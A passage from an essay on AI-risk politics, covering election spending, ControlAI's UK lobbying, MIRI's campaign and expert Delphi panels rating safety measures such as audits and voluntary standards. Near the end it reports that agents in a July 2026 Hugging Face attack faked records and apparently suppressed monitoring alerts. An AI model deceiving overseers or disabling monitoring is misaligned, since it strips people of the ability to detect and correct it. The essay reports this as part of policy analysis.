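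Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI safety. In the general election, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most on in a competitive race, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina, lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either network lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

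### Do politicians respond?

ControlAI tries to reach politicians without waiting for a mass movement. Its staff brief legislators about the risk of extinction and ask them to publicly support a ban, while its website helps people write to their representatives. In Canada, a group of more than 30 lawmakers has taken up the issue. Lawmakers have gone further in Britain, where ControlAI wrote a bill for Alex Sobel and more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter to the prime minister in September 2026.

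The signers came from parties that rarely agree. Stan reports that they included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party; Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister; and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. This is good evidence that politicians will take the danger seriously when someone explains it to them. But only about one in 20 members of the two houses signed, and the government refused to support the bill.

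Parliament has since paid more attention to AI. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP from Plaid Cymru, was due to lead the first House of Commons debate on regulating advanced AI in November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). ControlAI may deserve some of the credit, though the Hugging Face attack would probably have prompted debates anyway. Ministers have struggled to agree on how far rules should go and even which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

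The British campaign has won over individual politicians but not the government. ControlAI persuaded many of these politicians directly, so the campaign provides little evidence about the effect of mass education. If a few dozen meetings can produce a bill, briefing legislators may be a cheaper first step than advertising to millions of people. But a government will probably want to know that voters support it before it imposes real costs on companies and consumers.

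### Campaigning and teaching

A campaign tries to win support for a demand, whereas teaching helps people understand AI well enough to judge the demand for themselves. MIRI's latest public effort is a campaign. In a video released in November 2026, MIRI warned viewers that superintelligence threatens everything they love. It planned to show the video in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. MIRI's chief executive said that the public "never agreed to the risks".

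In *rcc's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubts that the video will convince newcomers, because it neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would lead to extinction. Some viewers may even confuse the term with "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI in general. Another commenter replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI might kill everyone, so the video does not need to argue the case. The polls partly support that reply. People who are already worried may need a reason to act more than another argument, but the video could still fail to persuade the 25 percent of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had little or no concern.

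*Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018, has attracted more than a million students. It explains ideas such as machine learning and neural networks but doesn't ask students to support any policy. Studies of AI courses in schools usually test what pupils know, or how they feel about AI, soon after the lessons end. There is no good evidence that such courses make people more likely to vote on AI or contact a politician about superintelligence.

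Understanding AI may make people more cautious about using it. In a series of studies published in 2025, Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. But this correlation does not prove that teaching people about AI would change their behavior, and people who are reluctant to use a chatbot would not necessarily support an AI treaty.

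Teaching students about AI in school may also take too long to help. A 13-year-old who starts a course today cannot vote for five years in most countries, and Amodei fears that a dangerous group of agents could appear much sooner. Teaching adults, journalists and officials could help more quickly. Such teaching would be useful even if superintelligence is decades away, because people who understand AI can better judge whether a proposed rule would do what its supporters promise.

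### Could raising the alarm do harm?

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Hoes and Gilardi tested this fear in their experiments. People who read about extinction did not consistently become less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and participants in every group considered those harms more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10, but the effect disappeared in a larger follow-up.

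Institutions might still be distracted even if individuals are not. A person can worry about both job losses and extinction, but a regulator with 36 staff has to decide what they will work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Some measures avoid this conflict, such as incident reports and independent tests, which can reveal both present harms and signs of lost control over AI.

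Alarm could also divide the parties, which would make a lasting halt much harder. So far there is little sign of a split among voters. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes on data centers, and the British letter had support from several parties. But politicians may have a reason to create a split. A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in closely contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which publicized the poll, campaigns on climate change and wants candidates to take up the issue.

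Teaching people more science might not end such a split. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues found that the Americans who knew the most science were the most divided over climate change, rather than the most worried about it, because people with different cultural values used their knowledge to defend opposite conclusions. Campaigners who want a treaty to outlast several governments therefore have good reason to recruit supporters from both parties before views on AI become part of people's political identities.

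Fatalism is another danger, since people who believe that extinction is inevitable may see no point in acting. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages about other dangers and found that the messages generally changed attitudes and behavior in the intended direction. They found no conditions under which the messages backfired, and messages that told people what they could do worked better. Many of these papers were about health, though, where people can often act on their own, for example by quitting smoking. Nobody can stop superintelligence alone, so campaigners may find it harder to convince people that their actions matter. Nobody appears to have tested whether warnings about AI make people give up.

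Finally, warnings can advertise the technology, as they did with some of Yudkowsky's early readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the recent boom, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed increased the fear. That is plausible for investment since 2022, but it does not explain the earlier cases. If companies are using warnings to win over the public, they are not succeeding. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Investors and governments may respond differently, since both can hope to profit from a powerful technology that frightens everyone else. Campaigners can make the warning less attractive to them by explaining why the builders of a superintelligence might be unable to control it, but this takes more argument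 than a short advertisement usually contains.

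## Which remedies do panels of experts rate as workable?

Politicians can choose from dozens of measures to address public concern about AI, but none has been tried on a superintelligent system, so several research teams have asked specialists to rate them. RAND, an American research organization, consulted 24 experts in the United States and found little enthusiasm for mandatory audits, while 76 experts in an earlier survey ranked audits near the top. The two groups largely answered different questions, and neither could check its answers against results.

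### How a Delphi study works

RAND developed the Delphi method during the Cold War to collect expert judgments on subjects with little data. A team led from MIT used it to study the risks of AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe a fairly standard procedure:

1. The organizers wrote the questions and tested the rating scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered. The team had planned to count a $10 billion loss as a catastrophe, but some risks already cost more than that every year, so it raised the figure to $100 billion.
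2. They recruited 272 people who had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.
3. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings anonymously and could add written reasons. On most questions they rated only risks in their own fields.
4. In October the organizers showed them charts of the group's ratings, along with the unsigned reasons, and let them revise their answers.
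5. The organizers repeated this in November and analyzed the final answers. By then 214 people had completed all three rounds.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Seeing other people's reasons can correct a misunderstanding or reveal a fact that someone had missed. RAND also has a version for judging policies, *ROMPER* (Grant and Smart, 2024), in which experts rate each policy over three online rounds for its effectiveness and how readily governments could implement it.

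Whether a panel agrees depends partly on how its organizers define agreement. Suppose 20 people rate a measure from 1 to 5, and nine give it a 5, eight a 4 and three a 3. Ojanen and colleagues, who studied European AI policy, would call this a high level of consensus because 85 percent chose one of the top two scores, above their cutoff of 80 percent. Saeri and colleagues would find no consensus if this were one of their questions about responsibility. For those questions, they also require more than 60 percent to choose the median score, and only 40 percent chose the median of 4 here.

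The European study was a Policy Delphi, a variant meant to bring out disagreements rather than settle them. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. The second-round questions were mostly about new policy options, and participants received only general findings from the first round, so the study can't show whether the experts changed their minds after hearing from one another.

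### RAND's experts preferred voluntary measures

Romanosky and colleagues ran RAND's three rounds of questions in January and February 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They asked experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might lead people to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. For most of the 11, the experts were unsure whether the measure was desirable and whether it was feasible.

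The experts thought the most promising remedies were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Such incentives include bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems, and legal safe harbors, which protect researchers from being sued for looking for such flaws. The experts thought the least promising remedies were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

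An unofficial summary of Romanosky and colleagues on the website ThinkTankWeekly adds that the experts expected the measures to work best on AI developers and worst on malicious users. If so, the measures may help more against loss of control than against deliberate misuse, because loss of control depends heavily on what developers do.

Companies and states can adopt the two remedies experts favor without waiting for the federal government. But under these remedies, a company can still withhold the information that would embarrass it most, as California alleges OpenAI did with most of its testing incidents.

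The panel's growing scepticism about feasibility over the three rounds could reflect persuasion or conformity, but average ratings can also fall because optimists leave. If 16 of 24 people rate a measure 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 and the other eight rate it 4, the average is 2.7. If those eight drop out before the last round, it falls to 2. ThinkTankWeekly's summary mentions 16 experts instead of 24, which may mean that a third of RAND's panel left before the end.

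### Why another panel favored audits

In 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues published a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures to reduce risks from general-purpose AI. Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed that each would reduce risk in all four areas the survey covered, and more than 40 percent included each in their preferred combination of measures.

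Only 25 percent chose bug bounties, which are in RAND's most promising category. Only 17 percent chose registering large training runs in advance, although an international halt would depend on governments knowing about them.

The two panels disagree about audits mostly because they were asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues' survey assumed that audits were legally required and regulators were competent, whereas RAND's experts had to consider whether American politicians would pass such a law. An expert could consistently believe that audits would work well if Congress required them and that Congress will not require them.

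The timing and location of RAND's study made its experts more likely to be pessimistic about mandatory rules. President Trump took office during the study and immediately revoked the executive order that required reports on large training runs. California's governor had vetoed a strict safety bill a few months earlier. The other survey appeared when the EU had just passed binding rules in its AI Act and was working out what developers would have to do to comply.

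The two groups also had different expertise. The 76 included specialists in infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI safety, while RAND chose people who worked on AI technology and policy. An expert on biological weapons may be good at judging whether an audit would detect a dangerous model, but has no special insight into whether the Senate would require one.

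But politics does not explain the whole difference, because RAND's experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable as well as whether they could pass. Some may have doubted that auditors could recognize a dangerous model. The other survey assumed competent regulators, which partly set that problem aside.

Experts can be doubtful even where binding rules exist, as the European panel was. Ojanen and colleagues consulted officials, academics and think-tank staff in mid-2024, just as the AI Act was becoming law. The policies the panel found most desirable, such as giving citizens a larger role in governing AI, also seemed less likely to happen. This panel's views are less relevant to superintelligence than those of the other panels, because several members said they worried more about nearer-term harm to society than about extinction.

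### How much risk would practical measures remove?

Unlike the other studies, Saeri and colleagues asked experts for the probability of a catastrophe with and without extra safety measures. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or human rights. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

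The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they are doing but add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average answers for the four risks most relevant to superintelligence.

| Source of catastrophe | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
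|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 17% | 9% | 47% |

The experts expected ordinary, affordable measures to remove about half the risk, which is a strong argument for adopting them. But the measures would still leave a 9 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, far more than regulators accept from dams or power plants, which suggests they are not enough. The rows can't be added together because they overlap. For example, a system with dangerous capabilities might cause a catastrophe because its goals conflict with people's.

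The halving assumes that companies and governments make the effort. If the chance of that were one in four, the expected reduction in the last row would be 2 percentage points instead of 8. The result is also weak evidence about extinction, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. A measure might prevent many such attacks and still fail against a superintelligent system.

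The study also does not show which measures would produce the benefit. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have been thinking of better company testing and another of licensing. The team did not ask whether any particular measure was feasible or effective, and recommends a separate Delphi study to find out.

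The table below compares what the four groups thought.

| Measure | Rated effectiveness | Rated feasibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | One of the two most promising of 11 kinds overall | Possible without federal action | Romanosky and colleagues |
| Voluntary safety standards | One of the two most promising overall | Possible without federal action | Romanosky and colleagues |
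| Mandatory audits and safety standards | Among the least promising overall | Comprehensive federal measures unlikely for 5 to 10 years | Romanosky and colleagues |
| Incident reports, outside audits and risk assessments before release | Over 60% agreed that each would reduce risk | At least 91% thought each technically feasible | Uuk and colleagues |
| Bug bounties | 25% would include them in their preferred combination | At least 91% thought them technically feasible | Uuk and colleagues |
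| More citizen participation | Not rated, but desirable | Less likely than desirable | Ojanen and colleagues |
| Unspecified "pragmatic mitigations" | Would remove about half the risk of catastrophe from conflicting goals | Not rated | Saeri and colleagues |

### How far to trust the ratings

RAND's panel was small. If half of 24 randomly chosen experts favored a measure, the true share among all experts could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. With 272 experts, the range would be about 44 to 56 percent. But neither group was a random sample. The MIT team could track 826 of the people it invited, and only 20 percent of them completed the survey. People who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues.

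The panels are also not fully independent. Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote the RAND study, is a listed author of the MIT-led one, and many of that study's authors served on its panel. The panels also included few employees of the companies that build the most capable AI. Nine members of the MIT-led panel said they worked for one, and the European study received two answers from industry in its first round and one in its second. Such employees have a financial interest in the answers, but they know the most about what the companies could do.

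The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher chance than forecasters with good track records do, and their experts rated only subjects they specialized in. Even with mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, including the risk of people seeing offensive or harmful content produced by AI. Some experts may have given every risk a few percentage points simply because the survey listed it. If that habit added 5 points to each answer, the measures would cut the real risk from conflicting goals from 12 percent to 4, a reduction of two-thirds instead of half.

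An average can also hide deep disagreement. Suppose half of a panel puts the risk at 33 percent without safety measures and 17 percent with them, while the other half puts it at 1 percent either way. The panel's average is then 17 percent without the measures and 9 percent with them, as in the study, but no expert on the panel gave either answer. The real answers were not so neatly divided, but Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. Conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities were among the subjects on which they differed most, because there are no past cases to guide them.

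The experts also differed over who should act. One panel member wrote that governments have "extreme responsibility for managing these problems, even more than private companies". Another wanted the emphasis on developers, comparing them to social media platforms that spread false claims. Most assigned high responsibility to both. Much of this dispute is about what governments and developers should do, which evidence alone can't settle, though further research could show what each is able to do.

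Peter Slattery, one of the study's designers, told MIT Sloan that "laws, treaties, and other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary" because competition discourages companies and governments from slowing down. This is his interpretation, since the panel never compared voluntary measures with mandatory ones. Its results therefore don't show whether RAND's experts were right to prefer voluntary standards.

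All four groups answered before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack made strict rules more feasible by giving politicians an example to point to, and members of Congress have since proposed several. It may also have made some rules look less effective, because the agents faked records and, according to California, suppressed monitoring alerts. An auditor who relies on a company's tests and logs could miss this kind of behavior. A new panel might therefore rate mandatory audits as more likely to pass but less effective.

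### Were RAND's experts right about Washington?

RAND's experts thought that the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills. This fits the prediction but is only weak evidence for it, because less than two years have gone by. Even if the chance of such a law within five years had been 50 percent, spread evenly over the period, the chance of seeing none in the first two years would have been about 76 percent (0.5^(2/5) ≈ 0.76).

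In June 2026, however, the federal government used export-control law to force one of Anthropic's models off the market. RAND's experts had found government restrictions on particular companies to be among the least promising measures. This restriction was improvised and aimed at a single model, so it does not contradict their prediction about comprehensive measures. But it shows that alarmed officials can act quickly even when a similar measure looks politically hopeless as a general law.

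The experts' hopes for the states look better founded. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Many dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and biased decisions, not loss of control of AI. The few that addressed loss of control went beyond the voluntary measures that RAND's experts favored. California and New York made disclosure compulsory, and Illinois legislators voted to require outside audits.

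Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the way California carries out its AI law will affect how the rest of the country and other governments regulate AI. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

Congress could override state safety rules, as the FRONTIER Act would. RAND advises pursuing measures that don't need the federal government, but state laws depend on Congress leaving them in place. Companies could keep their voluntary standards even if Congress overrode state laws.
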